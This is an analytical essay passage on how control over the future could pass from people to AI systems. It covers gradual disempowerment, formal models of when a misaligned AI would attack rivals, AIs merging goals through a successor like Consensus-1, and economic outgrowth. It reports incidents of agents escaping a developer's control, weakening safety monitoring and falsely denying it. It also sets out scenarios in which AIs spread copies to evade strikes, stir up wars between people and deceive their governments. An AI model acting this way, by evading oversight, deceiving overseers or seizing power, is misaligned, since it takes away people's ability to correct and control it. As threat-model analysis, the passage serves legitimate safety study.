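Obedient AI systems that start with most of the resources eventually lose that lead if obedience permanently slows their growth. Suppose four obedient systems and two misaligned ones each start with the same resources. The misaligned systems double their resources every year, while the obedient ones double theirs nine times every ten years. After ten years the misaligned systems have grown 1,024-fold and the obedient ones 512-fold, so the four together have only as much as the two. The four have a third of the total after twenty years and a ninth after forty.

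A one-time disadvantage is much less serious than a continuing one, unless the winner takes everything. One critic of the gradual-decline stories gave an example of two AI companies, one of which cares about human control. That company is equally likely to start anywhere from three months behind the other to three months ahead, so it has a 50 percent chance of winning. If it spends an extra month on safety, it has to start more than a month ahead to win, and its chance falls to one in three. If the safety work also has only a 50 percent chance of success, the chance that people end up in control falls to one in six. If the loser survives, the extra month reduces the company's share slightly, and only once.

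Wei Dai, a computer engineer who debated the assumption with Christiano at length, raised a problem that is harder to quantify. People can't copy a strategy they don't understand. A system that respects its users' wishes from day to day has to explain its plans or simplify them, while a misaligned rival can act without doing either. The users could tell their system to do whatever works and report back later, but then they would no longer be directing it.

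A misaligned system could also release a disease that harms people but leaves its own computers untouched. People can't copy that strategy, because they would be vulnerable to the disease themselves. The four governments would need defences against such attacks before they could rely on the assumption. A head start would help, and Kosoy suspects that aligned systems must have a substantial one over all misaligned systems.

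### Gradual disempowerment

Critch's story is mainly about companies. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors extended the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and restated it in the conference paper *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well only because they needed people to take part. Once machines do the work more cheaply, institutions can grow even if no one flourishes. Officials and managers who keep people involved lose out to those who don't. These pressures reinforce one another. A government that might restrain automated companies may depend on them for its revenue, and voters may learn about the problem from media that AI systems write.

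Human-directed systems can escape direction without any system seeking power and without a sudden jump in ability. Kulveit has argued that most AI systems will serve institutions, such as ministries and corporations, rather than individual people. If these institutions are less loyal to people than they appear, systems aligned with them will extend that disloyalty.

Tom Davidson, whose work on coups came up earlier, thinks the convincing versions of the argument that human-directed systems could escape direction either depend on misaligned AI or leave a few people in control. He expects people to lose their wages, but somebody will still own the machines, and governments can tax the income. He can't see how Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power if they had truthful superintelligent advisers. They are few enough to reach an agreement, and they would badly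 want one. He guesses that, if alignment is solved, everyone losing power is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

A defender of the theory answered with a simple model. Two teams of people and AI compete, and the stronger one survives the week. The first team tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. The second tells its AI to do the same, but only if its people stay in charge. The first team wins, but its people are no longer in charge. A critic replied that the second team's AI could seek power exactly as the first team's does and let people decide how to use what it gains. Keeping people alive would cost very little, since feeding everyone now takes about 1 percent of the world's output.

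Another participant thought this standard was too low, because living as comfortably as people do today takes nearly all of today's output. That share shrinks as the economy grows, but companies and countries would have to give it up in the early years, when falling behind would harm them most. Davidson's critics have a stronger argument here than with the two-team model, which assumes that only one team can survive.

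Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different, sociological objection, arguing that such scenarios contain feedback that makes matters worse but hardly any that makes them better. They depict a society sliding towards disaster with no serious opposition, which has rarely happened in history. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened, as when a rumour of bankruptcy starts a run on a sound bank. Fear of AI could therefore cause strikes, bans or civil conflict well before AI can displace everyone. Jedlička is right that people would fight back, but resistance in one country doesn't slow the others, and a state busy with riots may fall behind a rival that has suppressed its own.

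If Davidson is right, drift usually ends in a harsher world of factions, where a few people still command the AI systems. It leads to a world of many misaligned AI powers mainly when the systems were misaligned from the start and competition kept people from noticing. In an outcome between these two, every ministry and company keeps following its rules, like the dead dictator's system on the island, and no living person can change them.

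### How much direction companies have in 2026

AI companies already have only partial control over their systems. In July 2026, AI agents escaped OpenAI's control and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and two outside firms published technical reports on the attack the next month (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In another case, OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki and ran their own message board on it. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. On 20 October, according to ABC News, OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied having done it. OpenAI said that this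 might be harmless over-persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

In these cases, OpenAI lost control of its systems for a time without fully understanding why, though it was able to investigate afterwards. The cases do not prove that the agents have lasting goals of their own.

Outsiders often find out late, if at all. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes OpenAI as saying that it had regarded the wiki case as a kind of misalignment it had already disclosed, and that the field has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Fortune (2026) noted that no American law requires companies to report it. The EU's AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models 15 days to report a serious incident, and two days for the most severe. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report about the wiki, but wouldn't say when. After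 the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them said the company had refused to answer.

Counts of incidents therefore depend as much on what companies disclose as on how their models behave. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 cases from public documents, 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic's large share probably reflects what it chooses to publish more than how badly its models behave. Two more cases came anonymously from companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

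Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous rating was "very low", as the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that it has missed severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, but only "somewhat likely" that it could contain such a model. It lists among the limits of its methods that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

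METR reviewed this assessment in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

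This reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable. If people are safe because the systems are too weak to do much harm, they will need real direction over those systems before the systems become strong, and they may not have long to establish it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI-run research was low for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A company that lets AI do more of its research because its competitors do is in much the same position as Critch's board.

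### Getting a system back under direction

Critch suggests that developers give each system a strong aversion to pushing people aside, and that governments reduce the competitive pressure. A regulator could, for example, require every automated company to hold the same meetings with its board, so that no company loses by holding them. This is fairly easy to imagine within one country. The six states would need a treaty, and each would have to trust that the others' ministers were really reviewing decisions and not just signing them.

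One reader of the exchange thought Critch and Christiano disagreed most deeply about whether such vigilance could work for long. Critch's remedies suit systems that are honest but have slightly wrong goals, because good institutions can keep correcting such systems indefinitely. Christiano would rather fix the fault in the system, because he expects oversight to fail eventually if the fault remains.

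Davidson suggests that a half-aligned system may not stay half-aligned. If it is good enough to help with alignment research, each generation could make the next more loyal. If it isn't, it may do the research badly or sabotage it, and alignment would get worse. Early corrections would then matter far more than late ones. An alarming incident can prompt a correction, such as OpenAI's pause in September, but the company says it lost ground as a result, which is the penalty that the boards Critch describes are afraid of.

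People also need to be able to manage without the system while they correct it. In the version of the Production Web where the banks keep up, some people ask their governments to shut the companies down. The governments find that this would mean a civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they leave the companies running. A cabinet that kept a few officers trained to run the radar by hand could switch off its air-defence AI for a month to retrain it. Keeping the officers trained costs money every year and brings no advantage over rivals until the cabinet needs them, so it is an obvious thing to cut.

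How a system escaped human direction also affects the chance of bringing it back under direction. The automated chief executive whose board stopped meeting might still attend a meeting if the directors called one, and might help them work out what had gone wrong. A misaligned system that had been waiting for the meetings to stop would have strong reason to prevent the directors from calling another.

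## How many powers become one

A refugee from one of the six states needs another state to flee to, and people living under a misaligned system need a rival system that has a use for their labour. Both lose what leverage they have if one power takes over the rest, which it could do by attacking its rivals, outgrowing them or merging with them. How likely this is depends partly on whether the powers are governments with obedient AI systems or AI systems with goals of their own.

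### Striking before a rival is ready

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat an attack as a race between two AIs that both seek power. Each goes through a takeoff, which ends when the AI is free to pursue its goals and able to plan an attack or a defence. The leader then prepares an attack that would permanently disable the follower, while the follower prepares a defence that would stop any attack. Four lengths of time matter:

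- T is how long a takeoff takes, which they assume is the same for both AIs.
- L, the lag, is how long after the leader the follower begins its takeoff.
- A is how long the leader needs to plan and carry out its attack.
- D is how long the follower needs to plan and set up its defence.

Counting from the start of the leader's takeoff, the attack comes at T + A and the defence is ready at L + T + D. One power results if T + A < L + T + D. Since T is on both sides, this simplifies to

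A < L + D.

In one of their examples, A is 100, D is 50 and L is 51. If the unit is days, the follower prepares twice as fast as the leader and still loses, because its defence would be ready after 50 + 51 = 101 days, one day after the attack. They then suppose that both AIs have fewer resources, so that attack and defence each take 50% longer. The attack now takes 150 days and the defence is ready after 75 + 51 = 126, so the follower survives with 24 days to spare and the world has two powers.

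Scarcity helps in this example only because it doesn't change the lag. If the follower's developers also took 50% longer to catch up, the lag would be 76.5 days, the defence would be ready after 151.5 days, and the attack would succeed. A chip shortage could easily delay the follower's developers too, so limiting resources is a less reliable way to preserve several powers than it appears in this example.

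Nobody knows the real times, but the model also works with ranges. If the lag averages 60 days, an attack 6 days and a defence 3 days, the leader almost certainly wins. If the lag averages 15 days, an attack 30 days and a defence 3 days, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suspect that attacks will be quicker than defences unless defenders invest heavily, because of how cyberattacks work. Suppose a network has 100 flaws. The attacker finds one at random, and the defender finds and repairs one at random. The chance that the defender has repaired the flaw the attacker found is 1 percent. If the defender has repaired 99 flaws, the chance is 99 percent. Developers could therefore give their systems a head start by repairing flaws before a takeoff begins.

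In the model, AIs act without human approval. If both sides are governments whose cabinets take 20 days to approve a plan, A and D both rise by 20 and the result stays the same. In a mixed world, the delay may affect only one side. Take the case where the attack needs 150 days and the defence 126. If a misaligned system attacks without asking anyone and the defending cabinet takes 30 days to approve its response, the defence comes six days too late. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* lists this freedom to act alone among the main advantages of misaligned AIs. A cabinet could approve defensive measures in advance, but then it would direct its system less closely.

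With six powers, the leader has to win five of these races. If it had an independent 80 percent chance in each, it would win all five about 33 percent of the time. But if all six powers run nearly the same model, a single flaw may expose all of them, and the leader's chance could stay near 80 percent. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein favour a variety of systems for this reason, though they admit that developers may then find it harder to align them all with one method.

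### When an attack is worth trying

A power that could win may still choose not to attack. Let p be its chance of success, and let u_win, u_none and u_fail be the values it places on winning, not attacking, and attacking without success. On average, an attack is worth p × u_win + (1 − p) × u_fail. This is more than u_none if

p > (u_none − u_fail)/(u_win − u_fail).

A state whose rival has nuclear weapons that would survive an attack might value world domination at 10, its present situation at 6, and a failed attack at −90, because it would then lose its cities. It should attack only if its chance of success is above (6 + 90)/(10 + 90), or 96 percent.

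A misaligned system that controls a few data centres and expects to be shut down eventually might value winning at 10 and waiting at 2. It would value a failed attack at 0, since it would lose only what it expected to lose anyway. The chance of winning at which it would attack, its threshold, is then (2 − 0)/(10 − 0), or 20 percent.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect the AIs in their model to be aggressive. They think a failed attack might bring sanctions or retaliation, but would often leave the attacker not much worse off. If failure carried no penalty, any chance of success would be enough reason to attack. They conclude that the leader will almost always attack unless the penalty for failing is substantial. Nuclear-armed states face such a penalty, so the conclusion doesn't apply to them.

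The gap between 96 and 20 percent depends on what each power has to lose, and that can change. Suppose the state comes to believe that its AI can find every enemy submarine and missile launcher. It would then expect a failed attack to destroy its trade instead of its cities, and might value that outcome at 0. If it also expects its rival to overtake it soon, it might value waiting at only 2, and its threshold would fall to 20 percent. The leader's own position matters too. A dictator who expects his officers to shoot him has little to lose from a reckless war, though his citizens may have a lot to lose.

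A misaligned system, meanwhile, may do very well by waiting. AI 2027, a scenario from 2025, includes a misaligned system called Agent-5 that American officials trust. By the end of 2027 it could plausibly seize power openly, but people could probably still shut it down. It mostly follows the rules because people are giving it more authority anyway. If such a system values winning at 10, waiting at 9 and failure at 0, it should attack only if it is more than 90 percent sure of success. A trusted misaligned system can therefore be more peaceful than a desperate government, at least until people stop trusting it.

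Powers that don't know who is ahead also have reason to be careful, because a follower that spends its time preparing an attack may have no defence when the leader strikes. Each extra rival is another possible attacker, so six powers of roughly equal strength may all put defence first.

But the same equality could make them develop AI more recklessly. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either race to superintelligence or pause, and assumes that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The temptation to race is strongest when the states are closely matched, because cutting corners on safety may then decide who wins. Both will pause only if they think losing control of the AI would be bad enough compared with coming second. So two equal states might not dare to attack each other but still hurry to build a superintelligence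 that would end their equality.

### Whether the first to attack wins

Seth Herd, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that a world of obedient AI systems could be very unstable. He expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' instructions, partly because obedience seems easier to build than good values and partly because people who run AI projects like power. He doubts that the first owner will carry out a "pivotal act", an action that stops everyone else from building AGI. An early AGI would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. The attempt could fail or start a nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try.

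More and more people would then own AGIs that can improve themselves. Herd fears that sooner or later someone will tell theirs to hide, build robot factories underground or far from Earth, and keep making itself more intelligent until it has a working weapon. Better network security wouldn't prevent this, because the AGI could do most of the work out of sight. He compares the situation to a one-shot prisoner's dilemma with a growing number of players, in which whoever first stops holding back probably wins.

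One reader saw a contradiction. If the first attack wins permanently, it also stops every rival, which makes it a pivotal act, so pivotal acts can't be very difficult. If stopping rivals is too difficult, the attacker can't prevent someone from building a new AI that displaces it. Herd replied that an attack can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. People might delay it until it would be even bloodier, or the worst owner might be the one to attack.

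Timing probably resolves most of the contradiction. An early AGI might be too weak to stop its rivals, while a much stronger one could stop them ten years later. But the reader's point limits the argument, since an attack that kills millions and leaves one capable rival in hiding hasn't reduced the world to one power.

Other readers doubted that attackers have such an advantage outside biotechnology, or pointed out that every owner would have superhuman advice. An honest AI would warn its owner if a fight was likely to ruin everyone. This did not reassure Herd, because people often make bad decisions.

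He does accept that a handful of superintelligences under a few governments might coexist for a time, as nine nuclear-armed states do now. But he doesn't think this could last indefinitely unless the AIs find ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. The number of owners matters because any one of them can start a fight. Suppose each has a 0.1 percent chance per year of ordering an all-out attack. Over ten years, the chance that at least one does is about 6 percent with six owners and 86 percent with two hundred. Another reader noted that with more owners, an attacker would also face more enemies. This might make each owner less willing to attack.

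Herd hopes that the first governments with AGI will see the danger, ban further development, share the benefits widely and use their AGIs to enforce the ban. That could prevent the war, but it would do so by creating something close to a single power.

His argument depends on an owner ordering the AGI to hide and improve itself. A misaligned system needs no order and might start doing both as soon as it could. On the other hand, a million people with obedient AGIs probably include a few fanatics, while a million copies of one misaligned model may have no reason to fight each other.

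### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also stop a rival before its lead becomes decisive. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect sabotage. Rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on its training runs, and go as far as bombing its data centres. If every state expects this, none gains by rushing ahead. The three men call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

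In the model of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, sabotage can give the follower time to finish its defence. If the leader's attack takes 100 days and the defence is ready after 101, saboteurs need to delay the leader by only two days to save the follower.

The threat works only if states believe it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons they might not. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. Their leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very fast, a government might risk war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, though by then there might be little time to stop the AI.

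Fear of a decisive lead could cause a war even if no such lead is possible. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a state may still be quick to fire in a crisis if it fears losing its arsenal.

Misaligned systems are harder to deter in this way. A government's AI project needs large data centres whose locations its rivals can discover. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself to so many countries that no single strike could remove it. Retaliation also deters Agent-4 and its Chinese partner, Deep-2, less than it deters people. They expect to become irrelevant if they wait, and they would accept a considerable risk of destruction for control of whole galaxies.

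The two AIs also exploit the logic of sabotage by stirring up hostility to the American AI programme. The hostility grows until Iranian drones hit an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The governments see this as deterrence, but the AIs hope for a war between humans that would help them take over. They put their chance of success at only 10 percent. When the United States destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further, the AIs offer a deal instead.

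### Why rivals fight when they could settle

Because war destroys things that both sides want, there is usually some agreement that both would prefer. In 1995, Fearon explained why rational states fight anyway. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies this theory to conflict between AIs and people, but the same reasoning applies to two governments or two AIs.

Suppose A and B are competing for resources worth 1. A has a chance p of winning a war, and the war destroys a share d of the resources. A expects p(1 − d) from fighting, and B expects (1 − p)(1 − d). Together they expect 1 − d, so an agreement leaves them an extra d to share. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each expects 0.4 from fighting, and both prefer any agreement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6.

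This fails if the two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 from war. No agreement can give both that much, because 0.56 + 0.56 is more than 1.

Goldstein thinks AI makes disagreements about who would win a war likely. Test scores don't translate into a chance of winning, nobody has fought this kind of war before, and both sides can gain by bluffing. Misaligned systems might judge each other more accurately than governments do, but they might also be much better at bluffing.

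Two sides that agree about their odds of winning a war may still fight if those odds are about to change. Suppose A and B are equally strong today, but from next year B would win 90 percent of wars. This year's resources are worth 1 and all later resources are worth 10. A war at any time destroys a fifth of what remains, and the winner keeps the rest.

If A fights now, it expects 0.5 × 0.8 × 11 = 4.4. If A waits, B could expect 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.2 from fighting later. B won't settle for less, so A can get at most 2.8 of the later resources. Even if B gives A all of this year's resources, A ends up with no more than 3.8. A therefore attacks now, although both sides would do better with an even division of 5.5 each. B can promise this, but A knows B will have no reason to keep the promise.

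Some scholars explain Germany's decisions in 1914 by its fear of Russia's growing strength. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to prevent a similar shift in power. If power shifts gradually, the sides may be able to adjust their agreement as they go. A sudden shift leaves no time for that, and an AI that learns to improve itself could cause a very large one.

Some concessions also change the balance of power. Accepting an off switch weakens a system and gaining the right to improve itself strengthens it, so either could make the next negotiation harder. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a similar reason for doubting that a weaker AI would make concessions to a stronger one to avoid an attack: the stronger one could accept them and attack anyway.

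A war doesn't have to leave only one power, since the two sides may limit it. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. A side that fights a total war against a restrained opponent gets 0.3, and the opponent gets nothing. If q is the chance that the opponent will be restrained, restraint has an expected value of 0.4q and total war has one of 0.3q + 0.1(1 − q), so restraint is better only if q is above one half.

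To reach that level of trust, enemies rely on limits that both can recognise without discussion, such as a coastline or the rule against using nuclear weapons. Governments have borders, cities and civilians, so each has something the other can spare. AI systems may have none of these, so two misaligned systems would need other limits, such as leaving each other's power stations alone. It is unclear whether they would find any. If they didn't, a war between them would be more likely to continue until one system was destroyed.

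### Merging goals

Misaligned systems may be able to avoid war by building a successor that pursues both their goals and giving it all their resources. Suppose one system wants as many red paperclips as possible, and another wants as many blue ones. The red system has a 70 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy a fifth of all resources, so by fighting it can expect 56 percent of the present resources, and the blue system can expect 24 percent. Both would do better with a successor that spends 70 percent of the present resources on red paperclips and 30 percent on blue ones.

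The systems would have to be careful about how the successor combines their goals. If red and blue paperclips take the same resources to make and the successor maximises 0.7 × red + 0.3 × blue, it will make only red ones, because each red one adds more to the total. It will make 70 percent red and 30 percent blue if it maximises red^0.7 × blue^0.3, or if the agreement fixes those shares.

Each system also has to know that the successor has the agreed goals. Optimists point out that AIs can show each other their code, which gives them a way to check that people lack. Sceptics reply that an AI's goals may not be written in its code and may show only in its behaviour. If so, two AIs would be no better than two superpowers at guaranteeing peace by contract. A system could also show its partner one program and run another.

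The sceptics are probably right about systems like today's, which consist of vast numbers of learned values that even their developers only partly understand. More capable systems might overcome the problem. In AI 2027, Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and builds Agent-5 largely as readable code. If two rivals could both read such code, they could check a merger much more easily.

In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, Agent-4 makes two kinds of agreement. Its partnership with Deep-2 began as something like a corporate merger, with hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs working throughout a Chinese laboratory. Neither could seize power alone, so neither gained by betraying the other. But this arrangement depends on the two AIs still needing each other, and they can't rely on mutual need when they negotiate with Elara-3, the AI that serves the United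 States.

The three therefore design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce their division of space. It has to run on most of the world's AI chips, so manufacturers make new chips that can run nothing else. Producing enough of them takes nearly a year, and for the first few months governments shut down roughly 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Even when Consensus-1 is running, the AIs are only fairly certain that it has the goals they agreed on.

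Under the deal, Deep-2 gets half of space, and Agent-4 and Elara-3 get a quarter each. Deep-2 and Agent-4, the misaligned pair, get three-quarters between them even though they would probably lose a war, because Elara-3 shares its principal's dislike of death and risk. Suppose the United States values all of space at 10, a quarter of it and a safe Earth at 9, and a lost war at −90. By the formula for attacks, the United States should fight only if it is more than 99 percent sure of winning. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 value space in proportion to how much of it they get, and defeat at 0, they should fight only if they are more than 75 percent sure. Both sides therefore prefer the deal. A system that faithfully represents cautious people may get less for them than a reckless system would get for itself.

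Consensus-1 comes from AI 2027, where it leads to a much worse result. In the ending where the race continues, the American and Chinese governments each think their superintelligence is loyal. The two AIs negotiate what looks like a peace treaty and build Consensus-1 to enforce it, but Consensus-1 inherits their goals instead of the governments'. Two misaligned powers have merged, while the governments think that two human powers have made peace. In 2030, as the robot economy spreads into the areas where people live, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

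In a later version of the story, both AIs are loyal. Consensus-1 then serves both governments, and people flourish. The treaties in the two versions could look the same to a president, so it matters a great deal whether anyone tested the AIs before they began to negotiate.

Governments have sometimes merged without AI, as England and Scotland did in 1707, but they rarely give up their independence to a rival. An AI that enforced a treaty would let them keep their flags and parliaments. But if no government could overrule it, it would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition. AI systems that obey their governments could help create such an AI, because each government could have its own system check the design.

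Such a treaty would also require the governments to give up some of their ability to direct AI. An enforcer that obeyed any one of them would be useless to the others, so Consensus-1 puts the treaty above all later orders. The governments could keep some of that ability by allowing amendments that they all approve. Without such a rule, even a merger of powers that are all human-directed might create a power that no living person can redirect.

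### Outgrowing the rest

A power might also come to dominate the world without attacking anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that AI and robots can turn output into more workers, which then produce more output. Growth would speed up as an economy became larger, so a larger economy would widen its relative lead over a smaller one, whereas two economies growing exponentially at the same rate keep the same relative size.

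Forethought illustrates this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y(t) is an economy's size at time t, Y₀ is its starting size and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is kY, which is proportional to the economy's size. The economy would become infinitely large at t = 1/(kY₀), which is impossible, so the formula can apply only until growth meets physical limits.

Suppose the two economies start with 60 and 40 percent of world output. The larger economy's share rises to 69 percent after 60 percent of the time until its output would become infinite, to 86 percent after 90 percent of that time, and to 98 percent after 99 percent.

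Trade makes it harder for a single country to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, and if all other countries traded with each other, they would form a larger economy and grow faster. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output. Forethought notes that Britain's share rose about eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

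The leader might still depend on others for essential goods. Without the Dutch company ASML, for example, the United States would have to rediscover how to make the most advanced chip-making machines. Cutting off trade might reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level for a while. But if economies were doubling every year or faster, the loss would be brief, and a government might accept it to gain lasting dominance.

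Forethought considers copying the most serious obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest. Inventing a robot is difficult, but a rival can buy one and take it apart. American AI companies would also make money by teaching German workers to build better machines in German factories, and the factories would stay in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales, including to friendly democracies. Forethought thinks a country could outgrow the rest only with a large and well-coordinated effort. That effort might come from an American-led bloc that wants to leave authoritarian countries behind, or from a small group that has seized power in a coup.

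A reader of the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects much less copying, because once AIs do all the research, no human will know enough to leak or steal the important secrets. Even a small nation might then outgrow everyone if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. RAND, an American research institute, describes the disagreement more generally. One view is that rivals will imitate the leader and catch up, and the main uncertainty is how quickly. The other is that AGI may let the leader entrench its position permanently.

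A misaligned system could meet Forethought's conditions more easily than a democracy could. It has no companies that want to sell its inventions abroad, no engineers who might leave for a rival, and no voters who object to impoverishing their allies. It would still need materials and machines that other powers control, and those powers would see it growing. A rival willing to fight at 20 percent odds might attack long before the leader reached half of world output. Growth could therefore lead to war between misaligned systems in cases where nuclear-armed states would accept falling behind.

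A misaligned system that tries to grow by improving itself also faces its own alignment problem. In AI 2027, Agent-4 has to make sure that its successor, Agent-5, will serve it rather than some other goal. A system that isn't sure it can do this might improve itself more slowly, just as a government might pause because it fears losing control. That would give the system's less careful rivals time to catch up.

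Space could make a temporary lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a power that captured much of the rest would dwarf everyone else. Forethought isn't sure whether a country with 60 percent of world output could take more than 60 percent of the solar system, but a country with 90 percent of output could claim most of the solar system before others caught up. A Forethought podcast discusses whether the United States could keep its rivals out of space. SpaceX might give it about 99 percent of the world's launch capacity, though rivals could respond with jamming, hacking, lasers or strikes on launch sites.

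A single company might outgrow the world if it had a monopoly on the best AI. Forethought estimates that the rest of the world has productive machines, buildings and other equipment worth about $400 trillion. If the company began with $1 trillion and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Forethought thinks this is unlikely, partly because governments would probably intervene and partly because, soon after AGI, physical equipment may take about a year to double. It has since judged faster doubling more plausible, since AI might improve a lot through better software before anyone builds the factories.

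### Who rules afterwards

| How one power emerges | Rival governments with obedient systems | Rival misaligned systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | The leader who ordered the attack rules, perhaps with a few officers. | The system that won rules. |
| **Growth** | The government, bloc or company that owns the largest economy rules. | The system that grew fastest rules. |
| **Merger** | The governments that wrote the agreement rule together, or an enforcer rules on their terms. | A successor rules and pursues the goals of the systems that built it. |

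When the powers are governments, how they become one affects what kind of people end up in charge. An attack favours leaders willing to risk millions of lives, so Herd worries that the most vicious owner will win. Growth could leave a bloc of democracies in charge, but it could also reward a group that took over one country and stopped it from sharing its technology. A merger gives some say to every government that joins, including any dictatorships.

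None of these differences is likely to help people much if all the powers are misaligned. People may care which system wins if one of them happens to need human workers, but they take no part in the negotiations, and the successor's goals don't include theirs.

A human victor may also fail to keep control. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could use superintelligence to end the competition between nations and then find that the AI has become the ruler. The risk is greatest after an attack or a rush for growth, because a government in a hurry may give its system powers it can't take back. Winning does remove the pressure to skip safety checks to keep up with rivals, so a victor that still controls its system could test it properly.

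In a mixed world, people may get a share of space. Elara-3 can obtain a quarter of it for the United States and its allies because it is loyal to them and strong enough to make the other AIs bargain. The Chinese government gets none, although Deep-2, the AI it relies on, gets twice as much as Elara-3.

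## Which losses can be reversed

People could lose control over their future in a war, under a dictator, or under AI systems that nobody directs, and some of these losses would be easier to undo than others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) doesn't count a catastrophe as existential if people survive, keep or can rebuild enough of their civilisation, and still have or can regain real influence over it. A recovered society needn't have the same institutions as the old one. By the same standard, people could be healthy and rich for ever and still have permanently lost control over their future, if nothing they did could change how they were ruled.

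### What recovery requires

To recover from a loss, people have to be alive, have a means of reversing it, know that they need to use it, and have time to do so before the loss becomes final.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and very different circumstances, so anyone who predicts extinction must explain why no group could adapt. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, another species would probably build a civilisation within a few hundred million years. That civilisation wouldn't restore what people had lost.

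The means of reversing a loss could be a vote, a mutiny or an off switch, and it usually has to exist before the loss. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) want governments to build an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI work worldwide. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and expect the world to need a halt, but they think even people who doubt this should want the ability to order one. If governments built the switch and used it, Barnett and Scher would rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low, but the risk of a harmful permanent order as medium. A would-be dictator would have a strong reason to capture an institution that could stop every AI project in the world.

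Another lever is the ability to go back to the old way of working. Chin and colleagues describe how the payments company Klarna gave much of its customer service to an AI system that reportedly did the work of 700 people. The service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the company promised to rehire staff. Rehiring was possible because plenty of people still knew how to do the job, but a state that had left its air defences to AI for forty years might find nobody who knew how to run them.

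It also helps to have more than one way to limit the damage. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Chin and colleagues note that enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation would probably still have saved the passengers.

People may not know that they need to act. Carlsmith expects weak AI systems to fail in ways that serve as warnings, but he doubts the warnings will be enough. Developers who punish a system for lying may only teach it to avoid the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also give fewer warnings, because they can better predict when people would notice an attempt to gain power. And warnings are of little use if people can't agree on a response. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, but governments still haven't solved the problem.

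Time matters because the other three can be lost. Workers forget their skills, rulers find and remove the means of resisting them, and children grow up without knowing that life was ever different.

### Four losses compared

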